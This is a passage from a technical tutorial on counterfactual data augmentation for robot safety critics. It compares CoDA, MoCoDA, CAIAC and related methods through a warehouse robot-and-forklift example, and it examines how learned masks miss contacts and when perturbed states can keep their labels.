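The next position depends on the current position x_R, the action a, the forklift's position x_F, and chance events u_R such as a slipping wheel. The forklift's position is included because the forklift could get in the way.

Pitis and colleagues count a variable as a parent if changing it alone could ever change the outcome, however rarely. By that standard, nearly everything in a shared space influences everything else. A causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences, so the graph of a shared space contains almost every possible arrow, and none of its variables can be freely swapped between recordings.

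Their answer is the local causal model. It consists of the same equations restricted to one part ℒ of the space of states and actions, without the arrows that do nothing there. When the vehicles are far apart, the forklift drops out of the robot's equation:

$$x_R' = f_R(x_R,\ a,\ u_R) \quad \text{for } (s,a) \in \mathcal{L}.$$

A mask lists the arrows that remain at a particular state and action. Where the dynamics are smooth, the correct entry is 1 if the next value has a nonzero derivative with respect to the input, and 0 otherwise. With the vehicles well apart, the mask for the aisle is:

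| Input | Next robot state | Next forklift state |
|---|---|---|
| Robot state | 1 | 0 |
| Robot action | 1 | 0 |
| Forklift position and speed | 0 | 1 |

### CoDA, line by line

CoDA takes two recorded transitions and tries to make a third:

1. Compute the mask of each transition.
2. Divide each mask into independent groups. Two variables belong to the same group if a chain of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The aisle has two groups, the robot with its action and the forklift by itself. Several groups together also count as one independent group, so among four separated billiard balls the algorithm can swap two at once.
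3. Pick at random a group that is independent in both transitions.
4. Copy the first transition, and overwrite that group's state, action and next state with the values from the second.
5. Compute the mask of the new state and action. If the swapped group is still independent there, keep the new transition. Otherwise discard it.

Masking the originals screens out movements that had an outside cause. If the robot had just bumped the forklift in the second recording, the bump would have caused part of the forklift's movement, and that movement would make no sense in an aisle where no bump happened. Masking the result screens out movements that were harmless separately but would interfere once combined. For example, a forklift recorded at 2.1 metres, with the robot far away, passes the first four steps, but it would block a robot driving from 2.0 to 2.5 metres.

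For the robot and the forklift, with made-up positions for the other half of each recording, the swap looks like this:

| Transition | Robot (m) | Forklift (m) | Gap before (m) | Gap after (m) | Violation label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 2.0 → 2.5 | 9.0 → 8.8 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Second recording | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.2 → 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Combined | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.2 → 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

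The positions are those of the two vehicles' facing edges, so a gap of 0.5 metres is half a metre of empty floor. The last step masks only the start of the transition, when the gap is 1.2 metres. If the mask is a simple distance rule, its threshold must allow for the vehicles moving 0.7 metres closer during the transition.

The combined transition gives a safety critic information that neither recording contains. Under the probability rule from the first section, a violating state has a value of 1, so with γ = 0.9 this transition gives a training target of 0.9 for driving forward at a gap of 1.2 metres. The starting state may still have been feasible, since the robot might have avoided the violation by reversing.

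The 1 in the last column has to be assigned separately. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues labelled combined transitions with the simulator's own reward function, and in another they trained a classifier on the recorded rewards. A classifier can't learn to recognise violations from recordings that contain none, so someone must write down the separation rule and compute the gap.

The example works because the rule depends on both positions together, while the movements are independent of each other. Violations of a ban on collisions are harder to create this way, because CoDA's last step rejects interactions such as collisions.

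The same procedure can splice several consecutive steps, as long as the parts stay independent throughout. A critic could then train on the forklift's whole approach down the aisle, as the gap closes over two or three seconds, instead of on a single unsafe step.

### The icy room

A swap can pass every mask and still be wrong. The three masks in the algorithm describe three different neighbourhoods of the state space: one around each original and one around the combination. Pitis and colleagues prove that the argument for swapping holds if the groups are independent in all three and each group also follows the same equation in all three:

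$$f^{\mathcal{L}_1} = f^{\mathcal{L}_2} = f^{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}}.$$

Two rooms, one of them icy, illustrate the second condition. Within each room the floor is the same everywhere, so it makes no difference to how things move there, and the mask has a 0 between floor and movement. But the floor makes a large difference to movement between one room and the other. Suppose the algorithm combines a movement from the dry room with the floor of the icy one. All three masks mark floor and movement as independent, so the algorithm keeps the result.

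The robot from the first section needs 1 metre to stop. If ice cuts its braking to a quarter, it needs 4 metres. Swapped transitions could therefore show a robot on ice starting to brake 1.1 metres from a wall and stopping in time, and the critic would learn that this is a safe distance.

CoDA doesn't check this condition. Pitis and colleagues assume that the mask is enough to identify the neighbourhood, and they found this assumption reasonable in their simulations. Those simulations are weak evidence that it would hold in a warehouse with a wet loading bay. If the log includes the state of the floor, one precaution is to treat the robot and the floor under it as one group and always swap them together.

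### How many transitions come out

If n recorded transitions all lie in a region with m independent groups, each group can take its values from any of the n transitions, which allows n^m combinations. For the robot and the forklift, 100 transitions give 100² = 10,000 pairings, including the 100 originals. Pitis and colleagues give an example with four moving objects and 2,000 transitions, 80% of them free of collisions. The 1,600 collision-free transitions allow 1,600⁴ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion.

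When violations are rare, the usefulness of pairing recordings depends on how many of the pairings are unsafe. If the two vehicles are treated as points, each equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-metre aisle, about one random pairing in ten puts them within a metre of each other (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975), though the mask should reject the closest of these. Pairing 100 recordings could therefore produce hundreds of violations of the separation rule, even if the original log contains none.

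Still, the 6.5 trillion transitions contain only 1,600 different movements of each object, so if the forklift never braked hard in any recording, it won't brake hard in any combination.

CoDA also shifts the balance of the data, because it only creates transitions in which things don't interact. If a fifth of the real transitions contain collisions and augmentation makes the dataset eight times larger, collisions drop to 2.5% of the data. Pitis and colleagues limit this shift by setting the ratio of real to combined transitions by hand. They leave a full study of the bias to others, though their agents performed well with large shares of combined data.

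### What the CoDA experiments measured

The largest comparison used a version of the video game Pong, where an agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The state has three factors: two paddles and a ball. Pitis and colleagues trained the mask and the reward classifier on the same recordings as the agent. For comparison, they used an ensemble of seven networks to predict new transitions, a simple form of the model rollouts that perturbation methods use. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

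| Real transitions | Real data only | With equal model-generated data | With equal CoDA data | With three times as much CoDA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

With 25,000 real transitions, adding the same number of combined ones helped about as much as tripling the real data to 75,000, which gave 43.2%. The benefit shrank as the amount of real data grew, and too much combined data could hurt. With 25,000 real transitions, adding five times as many combined ones gave 38.4%.

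These are task success rates, and none of the paper's experiments measured constraint violations. An agent can become good at Pong with some impossible transitions in its training data, because most of the data is still correct. We can't infer from these rates that a safety critic would place the boundary correctly, and the errors that would move it are likely to be concentrated in the rare transitions where objects are close together.

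Performance in the experiments depended heavily on the mask, which came from three sources. In a simulation of bouncing objects, Pitis and colleagues read the true mask from the simulator, and the agent trained with it always did best. The second source was a transformer, trained on about 42,000 transitions to predict the next state. A transformer assigns each input an attention weight when it computes an output, and the researchers treated a weight above a small threshold as a sign that the input influenced the output. Agents trained with this learned mask did better than agents trained without augmentation, but considerably worse than those trained with the true mask.

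When Pitis and colleagues used the transformer that produced the learned mask to generate transitions directly, the agent did badly. The network was evidently good enough to identify which objects interact, but not to predict what happens when they do. This is the main argument for recombining recorded movements instead of simulating new ones.

The third mask was a rule that treated a robot arm's gripper and an object as independent whenever they were more than 10 centimetres apart. In tasks where the arm pushed blocks or pucks, it learned about twice as fast with this mask as with goal relabelling alone. The objects were only about 5 centimetres across, so the rule rejected many valid swaps. Pitis and colleagues think that is fine, and for safety data it seems clearly the right way to err, because rejecting a valid swap loses one candidate out of thousands, while accepting an invalid one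 trains the critic on a false transition.

### Objects that share an influence

CoDA can't swap two objects separately between recordings when both respond to a third. Suppose the robot and the forklift obey the same traffic light. The vehicles don't influence each other, but the light influences both, so arrows connect them through the light and the algorithm puts all three in one group.

*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases with a learned dynamics model. Each factor has a parent set, the variables that influence its next value. The robot's parent set is its own state, its action and the light, and the forklift's is its own state and the light. The method first draws combinations in which each parent set looks as it does in the recordings, even if the whole combination is new. For example, it could draw a robot state and a light that occurred together, then a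 forklift state that occurred under the same light. For continuous quantities, it fits a smooth density to each parent set and draws from that. The dynamics model then predicts the next states, and the mask restricts its inputs for each factor to that factor's parent set.

This makes it possible to predict the outcome of a combination that nobody recorded, because each part of the model only needs enough examples of its own parents. Pitis and colleagues derive how many samples are enough for a finite set of states S and actions A. Leaving out constants, the required accuracy and a logarithmic term, an ordinary model needs about |S|²|A| samples. A model with k separate mechanisms and m local regions needs about

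$$m k^2 \left(\frac{|S|^2 |A|}{m^2}\right)^{1/k}.$$

If each vehicle has 100 possible positions and the robot has 10 actions, |S|²|A| is a billion. With two mechanisms and two regions, one where the vehicles interact and one where they don't, the second expression is about 126,000. The reduction is smaller if there are many regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of objects.

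The MoCoDA paper explains why the same idea usually fails for the safety critic, where it would mean learning the risk of each object separately and combining the results. Pool balls that are far apart move independently for the next tenth of a second, but whether they collide later depends on where all of them are. A critic predicts far ahead, so it generally has to evaluate the objects together, which is a good reason to recombine the data instead of splitting up the critic.

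The harder of the paper's two tests used a simulated robot that sweeps boxes across a table with a hook. The recordings showed it sweeping one box to the side and leaving the other in the middle, but the task was to sweep both. TD3-BC, a standard offline algorithm, succeeded 0.7% of the time with the recordings alone and 38.7% with MoCoDA data. Pitis and colleagues then used their knowledge of the task to make rare box arrangements appear as often as common ones in the generated data, and success rose to 84.0%. With a dynamics model that ignored the mask, success was only 26.0%.

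The increase from 38.7% to 84.0% suggests a use for safety data that the paper does not try. A designer who can choose which combinations to generate can produce more in which the vehicles are a metre apart, instead of relying on random pairing.

To gain this control, MoCoDA generates the whole transition with a model, so the outcome is only as good as that model. CoDA instead copies each part's next value from a real recording, including any effects of chance, such as a wheel slipping. The MoCoDA paper points out that its own method isn't counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense. MoCoDA also doesn't always do much better than CoDA. In the simpler test, where an agent had to cross a square, TD3-BC needed 40.0 steps with the recordings alone, 21.4 with CoDA and 21.0 with MoCoDA.

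### Swapping only what the robot can't affect

Both methods need a complete mask, which is difficult to learn from recordings. CAIAC, the method in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024), learns only which objects the robot's action can affect at a given moment. It assumes that objects don't affect each other, or do so too rarely to matter.

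To find out whether the action matters for object j, they train a model to predict the object's next state, try 64 random actions in it, and measure how much the prediction varies:

$$C_j(s) = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s_j' \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(s_j' \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical. The first distribution is the prediction for one action, and the second is the average prediction over all actions. If C_j(s) is below a threshold, the robot can't currently affect object j, and CAIAC replaces the object's movement with one from another recording in which the robot couldn't affect it either.

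The first test was a simulated kitchen. In the recordings, a robot arm always did its tasks in one of a few orders, so some arrangements never occurred, such as a lit lamp with the microwave still shut. Armengol Urpí and colleagues then started the robot in random arrangements. It moved the kettle in 81% of attempts with CAIAC, 18% with CoDA and 7% without augmentation. For opening the microwave, the figures were 75%, 7% and 1%. Turning on a burner and sliding a cabinet open stayed below 15% with every method, and the remaining two tasks were essentially unsolved. The researchers suspect this is because few or no recordings showed the arm doing those tasks from its starting posture, and swapping objects between recordings can't add a movement that none of them contains.

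CoDA performs poorly here because of its learned mask. On a task where the arm pushes two cubes, the transformer's attention weights did not capture even the influence of a cube's position on its own next position. Pitis and colleagues had earlier succeeded on a similar task using the 10-centimetre rule.

A direct check of the invented transitions is more informative for safety than the success rates. Armengol Urpí and colleagues set the kitchen simulator to an invented starting state, replayed the recorded actions 50 times, and compared the outcomes with those in the augmented data. Most of CAIAC's outcomes were likely under the simulator, unlike most of CoDA's. The methods were much closer in how many of the possible arrangements they covered, at 52% for CAIAC and 48% for CoDA, compared with 30% for the original recordings. New combinations are therefore easy to produce, and their number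 is a poor guide to whether they could happen.

Some of CAIAC's shortcuts are poorly suited to constraint data. It leaves out CoDA's last step, the mask of the combined state, because the learned model would be unreliable in a state unlike any in the recordings. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small share of transitions will be impossible as a result. That share is probably small in a kitchen full of fixed appliances, but in the aisle the method could place the forklift at 2.2 metres and let the robot drive through it. CAIAC also has to predict the effects of random actions. The kitchen demonstrations didn't contain any, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues recorded extra data that did. Few people would want to do that with a real robot near a forklift.

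Even for task success, recombination isn't always better than using a learned dynamics model. CAIAC performed much better than the model when the training data always had the cubes in a line and the test scattered them, but it performed worse when there were few recordings and no misleading pattern.

### Better masks, and swaps in demonstrations

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) explain why attention weights make poor masks. A transformer can predict an object's movement accurately while giving some weight to irrelevant objects, and nothing in its training ensures that the true cause gets the most weight. When it doesn't, any threshold will let in false influences or miss real ones. *SPARTAN* replaces the weights with on-off connections and trains the network to use as few as possible while predicting about as accurately as a fully connected one.

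They scored each resulting graph by the number of arrows that had to be added or removed to correct it. In a version of Pong, SPARTAN averaged 1.51 errors and the thresholded transformer 6.37. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the averages were 1.17 and 6.29. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison, since they used the true graphs to help pick its threshold.

The score counts extra and missing arrows the same, but they are not equally bad for recombination. An extra arrow blocks a valid swap, while a missing one allows an invalid swap. Lei and colleagues did not use their graphs to generate data, so it's unclear how many false transitions one wrong arrow per graph would cause.

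Lei and colleagues also tested SPARTAN on recordings of real traffic, and the results suggest caution about distance rules. A driver can brake because of a car far ahead in the same lane but is often unaffected by one passing a few metres away in the opposite lane. Treating objects as independent when they are more than 10 centimetres apart suits a robot arm and a block, but drivers react to things long before they touch them. SPARTAN's graphs were closer than the transformer's to the influences that human annotators marked (6.84 wrong arrows against 10.6), although Lei and colleagues describe those labels as subjective.

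*RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) also applies swaps to imitation learning, where a robot copies human demonstrations. It divides each demonstration into phases at the points where the gripper opens or closes. Within a phase, it keeps the objects that matter to the action and replaces the others with versions from the same phase of another demonstration. Adding these swaps raised success at stacking three blocks from 58.7% to 69.3%, but the gain on two other tasks was only about two percentage points. Plain CoDA again did badly, lowering success in a test with groceries from 76.3% without augmentation to 10.7%.

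Applying this recipe to safety data unchanged would be a mistake. It assumes that the demonstrated action stays correct when objects irrelevant to the task move. A glass on the table is irrelevant to stacking blocks, but if a swap puts it in the arm's path, the data will contain a demonstration of knocking it over, labeled as correct. Another step of the method moves the target objects and adjusts the actions to match. Ameperosa and colleagues discard altered demonstrations that fail at their task, but someone training a safety critic would want to look through them first.

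*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates which state variables directly influence the reward and swaps the ones that don't. This could make a safety critic less accurate, because reward and cost often depend on different things. If the robot is rewarded for delivering parcels, the forklift may have no direct influence on the reward and would count as free to swap. But the swapped forklift could still block the robot, so the combined state may need a new violation label even though its reward is unchanged.

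*WhatIf* (2026) uses a learned causal graph inside a world model for robot manipulation instead of swapping recorded parts. Its experiments run in CausalWorld, a simulator that allows controlled changes to things like an object's mass or size. This gives pairs of trajectories with and without the change, so the model's counterfactual predictions can be compared with the true outcomes. The evaluation is more relevant to unsafe states than those of CoDA, MoCoDA and CAIAC because it includes collision rate and the accuracy of predicted contacts, which their results do not. The simulator can also report which objects are touching, so the graph can be trained on correct labels, whereas warehouse logs seldom record contact.

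## Why are recombined transitions least reliable when objects touch?

Recombination copies each object's movement from a recording in which the other objects did not disturb it. In a collision, each object's movement depends on the other, so neither recording contains the right outcome. Yet many of the violations a safety critic needs to learn about are collisions, shoves and other interactions.

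Even a perfect mask doesn't remove this conflict, because CoDA would use it to reject every swap that would produce contact. CoDA could still add near misses and breaches of a 1-metre separation rule, but not crashes, so a log with no crashes would still have none after augmentation.

### When the mask misses a contact

Suppose the robot in the warehouse aisle again drives from the 2.0-metre mark to the 2.5-metre mark, but the swapped forklift moves from 2.6 to 2.4 metres. The gap is 0.6 metres, and the vehicles close 0.7 metres during the step. At steady speeds they meet after 86% of the step, at the 2.43-metre mark. In the combined transition they keep going and overlap by 10 centimetres at the end of the step. If the algorithm splices on further steps, the vehicles pass through each other.

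In reality, the collision would have stopped the robot or thrown it back. Suppose the robot weighs 100 kilograms, the forklift weighs 3 tonnes, and they stay pressed together after the impact. If we ignore the motors, conservation of momentum puts both front edges at about 2.40 metres when the step ends. The forklift's copied position is nearly correct, but the robot's is off by 10 centimetres. A missed contact mostly corrupts the movement of the lighter object, which could be a person in a warehouse.

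The harm to the critic depends on where the violation label comes from. If it comes from a bumper sensor, the sensor's reading is part of the robot's state, and CoDA copies it along with the robot's position. Neither vehicle touched anything in its own recording, so the combined transition has a reading of "no contact" and a label of 0. The critic then trains on an example in which the robot drives into a forklift but the label is "no violation".

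The alternative is to recompute the label from the positions. Checking only the positions at each step can miss a crossing in between, as with the thin boxes in relabelling. It is more reliable to compare the swept paths, meaning all the floor that each vehicle covers during the step. In the aisle, this check correctly finds the time and place of the collision, but the recorded next state is still wrong. A critic that estimates the probability of a violation doesn't need that state, so one can end the trajectory at the contact, as with the wall added to an old recording. But a dynamics model trained on the full transition would learn that two vehicles can occupy the same space.

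CoDA discards a swap when it detects that the swap makes two vehicles touch. If the labels were recomputed, these swaps could instead serve as final transitions that end in a violation, provided that neither vehicle would have reacted to the other before they touched.

A few missed contacts can make most of the contact data wrong. Suppose an algorithm proposes 10,000 swaps, 200 of them involve contact, and the mask misses 20% of those contacts. Then 40 impossible transitions enter the dataset. If the mask accepts all the harmless swaps, these 40 are only 0.4% of the new data. But if the log holds 10 real collisions, 40 of the 50 examples of contact are physically wrong. If the labels are copied, a critic that can't tell the impossible transitions from the real collisions learns a collision risk of 10/50, or 0.2, when the true risk is 1. Recomputing the labels marks all 50 examples as violations.

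Average error would probably not reveal the problem, because swaps with no protection against impossible collisions can slightly lower that error. Pitis and colleagues trained a dynamics model on 2,000 transitions of bouncing shapes, and in one variant added swaps that treated every object as independent at all times. The model still overfitted, but its error on held-out data was slightly lower than without any swaps. They attribute this to the added randomness, which discourages a network from memorising its training data.

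### What rejecting contacts does to the rest of the data

CoDA shifts the data toward transitions without interactions. Its mask covers only the starting state and the action, so if the vehicles could touch from there, a correct mask leads CoDA to reject the swap whatever the outcome. This leaves a gap in the data where a safety critic has to extrapolate.

Rejecting only the swaps that end in contact is worse. Suppose the command "forward" moves the robot 0.5 metres in one of five recordings and 0.3 metres in the other four, because the wheels slip. The forklift is 0.6 metres away and advances 0.2 metres toward the robot. Only the longer movement causes a collision, so the true risk is 0.2. If the algorithm checks the swept paths and discards the collisions, every remaining example of this action ends safely, and the critic learns a risk of 0. Keeping the collisions as final transitions restores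 the risk to 0.2.

*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) selects data in which objects interact, whereas swapping favours data in which they don't. When a robot has to push a block to a goal, ordinary hindsight relabelling rewards trajectories in which the robot never touches the block, because the block is already at its relabelled goal. The paper's method keeps a relabelled trajectory only if the robot influenced the block, which made learning up to four times as sample-efficient. The same filter could find the real contacts in a log so that training replays them more often, which would offset the dilution from swapping, but only if the filter can recognise a contact, as the mask must also do.

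### How many contacts learned masks miss

Chuck and colleagues detect interactions by testing whether an object would have moved differently without another object. They train a model that can leave out any object, and compare how probable the recorded outcome is with and without that object. A large drop in probability when the object is left out means that it affected the outcome.

They compared this test with older methods, using the simulator's record of contacts as the correct answer. Interactions made up half the test cases, so always answering "no contact" would be wrong 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over five training runs.

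| Simulated task | Leaving an object out | Attention weights | Model gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 18.4 | 24.0 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Kitchen | 7.2 | 21.8 | 34.6 |

Attention weights are the kind of mask CoDA learns, and for the robot arm they did little better than guessing. The new test is much better, but these figures combine missed contacts with false alarms, and only missed contacts let impossible transitions through. An error rate of 5.1% could mean that the test misses no contacts or as many as 10.2% of them. In the example with 200 contacts, that is 0 to 20 impossible transitions.

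*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) reports missed contacts separately. Its model selects which objects to connect at each moment, and it predicts movement better than models that connect everything. In a simulation with three objects, where heavier ones could push lighter ones, it detected only 40% of the true pushes, averaged over two training runs. At that rate, about 119 of the 200 contacts would go undetected. This may be partly because training penalises every connection the model makes, to keep the graph sparse. A mask for safety data needs a heavier penalty for leaving out a real connection.

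Attention weights can overstate or understate influence. When a simulated ball bounced off a plank, the ordinary transformer that Lei and colleagues tested added many false influences, which only block valid swaps. On the kitchen recordings used by Armengol Urpí and colleagues, however, the transformer assigned the robot's action little influence over anything, including the robot itself, so the algorithm allowed physically impossible swaps.

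Some of these errors come from choosing the wrong cut-off. In a pushing task, CAIAC's influence measure separated cases with and without influence fairly well, with an area under the curve of about 0.9 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one). But it was judged against another rule of thumb, that the robot can't influence an object more than 7 centimetres away. Armengol Urpí and colleagues set the cut-off to maximise task success. For safety data, it would be better to set it by an acceptable share of missed contacts, such as 1%, regardless of how many valid swaps that rules out.

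Contacts are also rare in training data. In many of the tasks that Chuck and colleagues studied, they made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, or 200 to 10,000 examples in a dataset of 2 million states. A model that ignores contacts therefore loses almost no average accuracy. To compensate, Chuck and colleagues oversample states in which an object did not move as it would have on its own, until these make up about 20% of the training samples.

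Oversampling can't help if the log contains no contacts, which is the situation that augmentation is supposed to fix. If a mask is learned from careful driving, its training data doesn't include the robot and the forklift touching, so it has no examples of the influence it must detect. Recordings of harmless contact, such as a robot pushing boxes, may help if the network generalises from boxes to forklifts. The reported error rates don't measure this, because the methods were trained on data that included contacts.

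Learning to predict well doesn't guarantee a correct mask either. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides objects from a world model during training so that it learns which other objects help predict them. The paper describes the resulting sets as sufficient for prediction, not as true causes, because a hidden common cause can make one object help predict another that it doesn't affect. A sufficient set can also omit a real cause if another variable carries the same information.

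### Comparing the safeguards

CoDA's second check, the mask of the combined state, is necessary because a swap can create or remove an interaction. Orujlu and colleagues give the example of someone picking up a ball just before it hits another. The two balls no longer influence each other, so a causal graph drawn for the collision is wrong. *WhatIf* rebuilds its graph for every candidate action because grasping a block and pushing it produce different contacts.

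However, a learned mask is least reliable on combinations that nobody recorded, which is why CAIAC omits this check. Omitting it may hurt performance. When Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained a dynamics model on both real and CAIAC data for a pushing task with few recordings, the agent did worse than with a model trained on real data alone. They suspect that impossible transitions were the cause.

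A check that isn't learned avoids this problem. The 10-centimetre rule that Pitis and colleagues used for robot arms works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar arrangements, though they suggest that a better mask would also account for velocity. In the aisle, a fixed distance rule has to reject every start within 0.7 metres, even if both vehicles are barely moving, so it loses many valid near misses. Computing the swept paths keeps these near misses, but it requires the shapes and positions of everything that could touch, including the robot's elbow and any pallet it is pushing. This method also can't detect influence at a distance, such as when a driver brakes on seeing the robot.

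MoCoDA's learned dynamics model does little to help predict what happens after a contact. Pitis and colleagues show that it needs enough recorded examples of each parent set. When the vehicles touch, the robot's parent set includes the forklift, so the model needs recordings of the two in contact. The advantage of splitting the state into factors therefore largely disappears in a collision. The dynamics models in the CoDA experiments also reproduced collisions poorly, although they predicted the next state with low error. Over several steps, the shapes often drifted to a fixed point and stayed there.

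A physics simulator can compute what happens after contact without needing examples. Armengol Urpí and colleagues replayed their swaps in a simulator to grade them, and the same replay could also replace the wrong outcomes. *WhatIf* proposes copying a simulator and running different actions from the same state with the same random seed, but it does not report results yet. Only the swaps that involve contact need to be simulated, which is 200 out of 10,000 in the earlier example. Even a crude simulator prevents a robot from driving through a forklift, but the simulated aftermath is only as accurate as the simulator's values for mass, friction and stiffness.

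When the objects' shapes are known, it makes sense to use their swept paths to find the swaps that involve contact, then run those swaps in the simulator. A learned mask is still useful for influences that a geometric check can't detect.

### Which constraints suit recombination

Swapping can produce valid violations of safety rules about objects that don't touch. For other rules, the violation is a physical effect of one object on another. The table covers swapping without a simulator.

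| Constraint | Can swapping add valid violations? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | Yes, until the objects touch | The rule depends on both positions, but each object moves independently |
| Fixed speed limit | No, but copied labels stay correct | The robot keeps its recorded speed in every combination |
| Lower speed limit near people | Yes, if the person would not have reacted | The robot's speed can come from one recording and the person's position from another |
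| Limit on contact force | No | The force depends on the speed, shape and stiffness of both bodies, and neither recording contains it |
| No toppling | Only if the load and whatever tips it stay together | A load that falls when its forklift brakes also falls in another aisle, but a shelf that the robot would hit has no recorded fall |
| No spilling | Only by changing what lies below | The gripper, cup and liquid touch all the time, so the algorithm must copy them as one group |

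Recombination is probably best used to create violations of the lower speed limit near people. Logs contain many examples of fast driving on empty floors and many of people standing near slow robots, and combining the two produces examples that break the limit without any contact.

Toppling is difficult to handle even when nothing moves, because stacked objects hold each other up. A correct mask always connects two stacked boxes. CAIAC assumes that objects don't affect each other, so if the robot can't reach the stack, the algorithm may replace the lower box and leave the upper one in midair. If the label comes from the recording, the critic learns that the floating box is stable.

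An object can also touch another without influencing it. A gripper that brushes a heavy cabinet doesn't move it, so the test by Chuck and colleagues may detect no interaction. They suspect that ignoring such slight contacts sometimes helps an agent learn its task. But if the robot must not touch the cabinet, the brush is a violation, and the label should come from geometry or a contact sensor on the real robot instead of the mask.

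Whether a recombined transition is valid depends on where one divides the state. Suppose one recording shows a robot knocking over a cup of coffee on a bare table, and another shows a laptop on the same table. Adding the laptop to the first recording gives a valid example of coffee reaching a laptop, because the laptop doesn't affect the coffee until they touch. Swapping a fuller cup into a recording of a robot that carried its cup safely doesn't give a valid example, because the same motion might have spilled the extra coffee.

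## How are recorded states pushed toward the safety boundary?

Perturbation changes recorded movements, whereas recombination only reuses them. An algorithm can edit a recorded state directly, for example by moving a robot closer to a wall. It can also alter an action and use a dynamics model to compute where the robot would have gone.

### Editing a state or perturbing an action

The braking robot from the first section travels at 2 m/s and needs 1 metre to stop. Suppose a recording shows it 1.1 metres from the wall, where it can still stop in time. Changing the distance to 0.9 metres gives an infeasible state that the log doesn't contain.

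But the edited state no longer fits the entries around it. If the robot was coasting, the next entry, recorded a tenth of a second later, puts it at 0.9 metres. A transition from the edited state to the recorded next state would show the robot moving at 2 m/s without changing position. The algorithm therefore has to compute a new next state or edit a longer stretch of the trajectory.

Some edits produce states that no trajectory can reach. Suppose the robot can accelerate by at most 2 m/s each second, and a recording shows it 1.2 metres from the wall, driving away at 2 m/s. An edit moves it to 0.2 metres from the wall without changing its speed. The robot needs one metre to reach that speed from rest, so it would have had to start 0.8 metres inside the wall. The mistake is easy to spot here, but with a walking robot, people may not notice that the edited joint angles and speeds cannot occur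 together.

Perturbing the action avoids this problem if the dynamics model is accurate. The algorithm takes the robot at 1.1 metres and replaces its first tenth of a second of braking with coasting. The model predicts a position of 0.9 metres and a speed of 2 m/s. This is the same infeasible state as before, but a possible action leads to it from a real state. However, the model's errors accumulate over successive steps and are hard to check where the log has no data.

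### Perturbed driving logs

An early example of state editing comes from self-driving research at Waymo. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to imitate about 60 days of human driving. The network receives a top-down drawing of the scene, with vehicles shown as boxes, and predicts the car's path over the next two seconds. When trained on the recordings alone, it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

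Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded paths by moving the midpoint up to half a metre along each axis and turning the car there by up to 60 degrees, while leaving the start and end unchanged. They then fitted a smooth curve through the three points and discarded curves too sharp to drive. They kept paths that hit another vehicle or left the road, since the recordings had no examples of either. Refitting the path avoids the mismatch between neighbouring states, and the curvature limit removes many of the impossible states.

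The violation labels come from geometry. Training penalises any overlap between the car's predicted box and either another vehicle's box or the off-road area. The other vehicles keep to their recorded paths, even where a real driver would have swerved.

In simulation, the network trained without altered paths never recovered when it started out of position on a curve, while every version trained with them recovered in at least half of the 20 scenarios. Passing a parked car was harder. One version hit the car in 10% of scenarios, and the others hit it about half the time. To train the version that did best, Bansal and colleagues switched off imitation for a random half of the examples, so that only penalties such as the one for collisions counted. A network that imitates every path it sees will also imitate the crashes, a problem the RADT policy also had without its mark.

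### When may a perturbed state keep its old label?

Bansal and colleagues could compute new labels because they had a map and the positions of all vehicles. Without such a formula, it is tempting to copy the label from the original state. This is valid only if the original state's margin to the boundary exceeds the largest change that the perturbation can cause. With F as the worst constraint value under the best available actions, as in the first section, and δ as the perturbation, the condition is

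$$|F(s)| > \max_{\delta}\,|F(s+\delta) - F(s)|.$$

For the braking robot, F is the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. Suppose the perturbation changes the position by up to 5 centimetres and the speed by up to 0.1 m/s. Raising the speed from 2 to 2.1 m/s increases the stopping distance from 1.00 to 1.10 metres, so F can rise by about 15 centimetres in total. At 2 m/s, a robot 1.2 metres from the wall has a margin of 20 centimetres and keeps its label. A robot 1.1 metres from the wall has a margin of only 10 centimetres, so the perturbation can leave it unable to stop in time.

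The required margin also depends on the label and the speed. For the plain violation label, 5 centimetres is enough. At 4 m/s the infeasibility label needs 25 centimetres, because the same error in speed adds more to the stopping distance when the robot is moving faster. No small margin is enough where the dynamics change abruptly. If a robot brakes on dry floor 2 metres from the wall, beside a patch of ice, moving it a few centimetres sideways onto the ice raises its stopping distance from 1 metre to 4.

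Copied labels are therefore reliable well inside the safe region, where they add little to a critic's training, and unreliable near the boundary. If every recorded state is safe, every copied label will also be safe, so copying can't introduce a first violation into the data.

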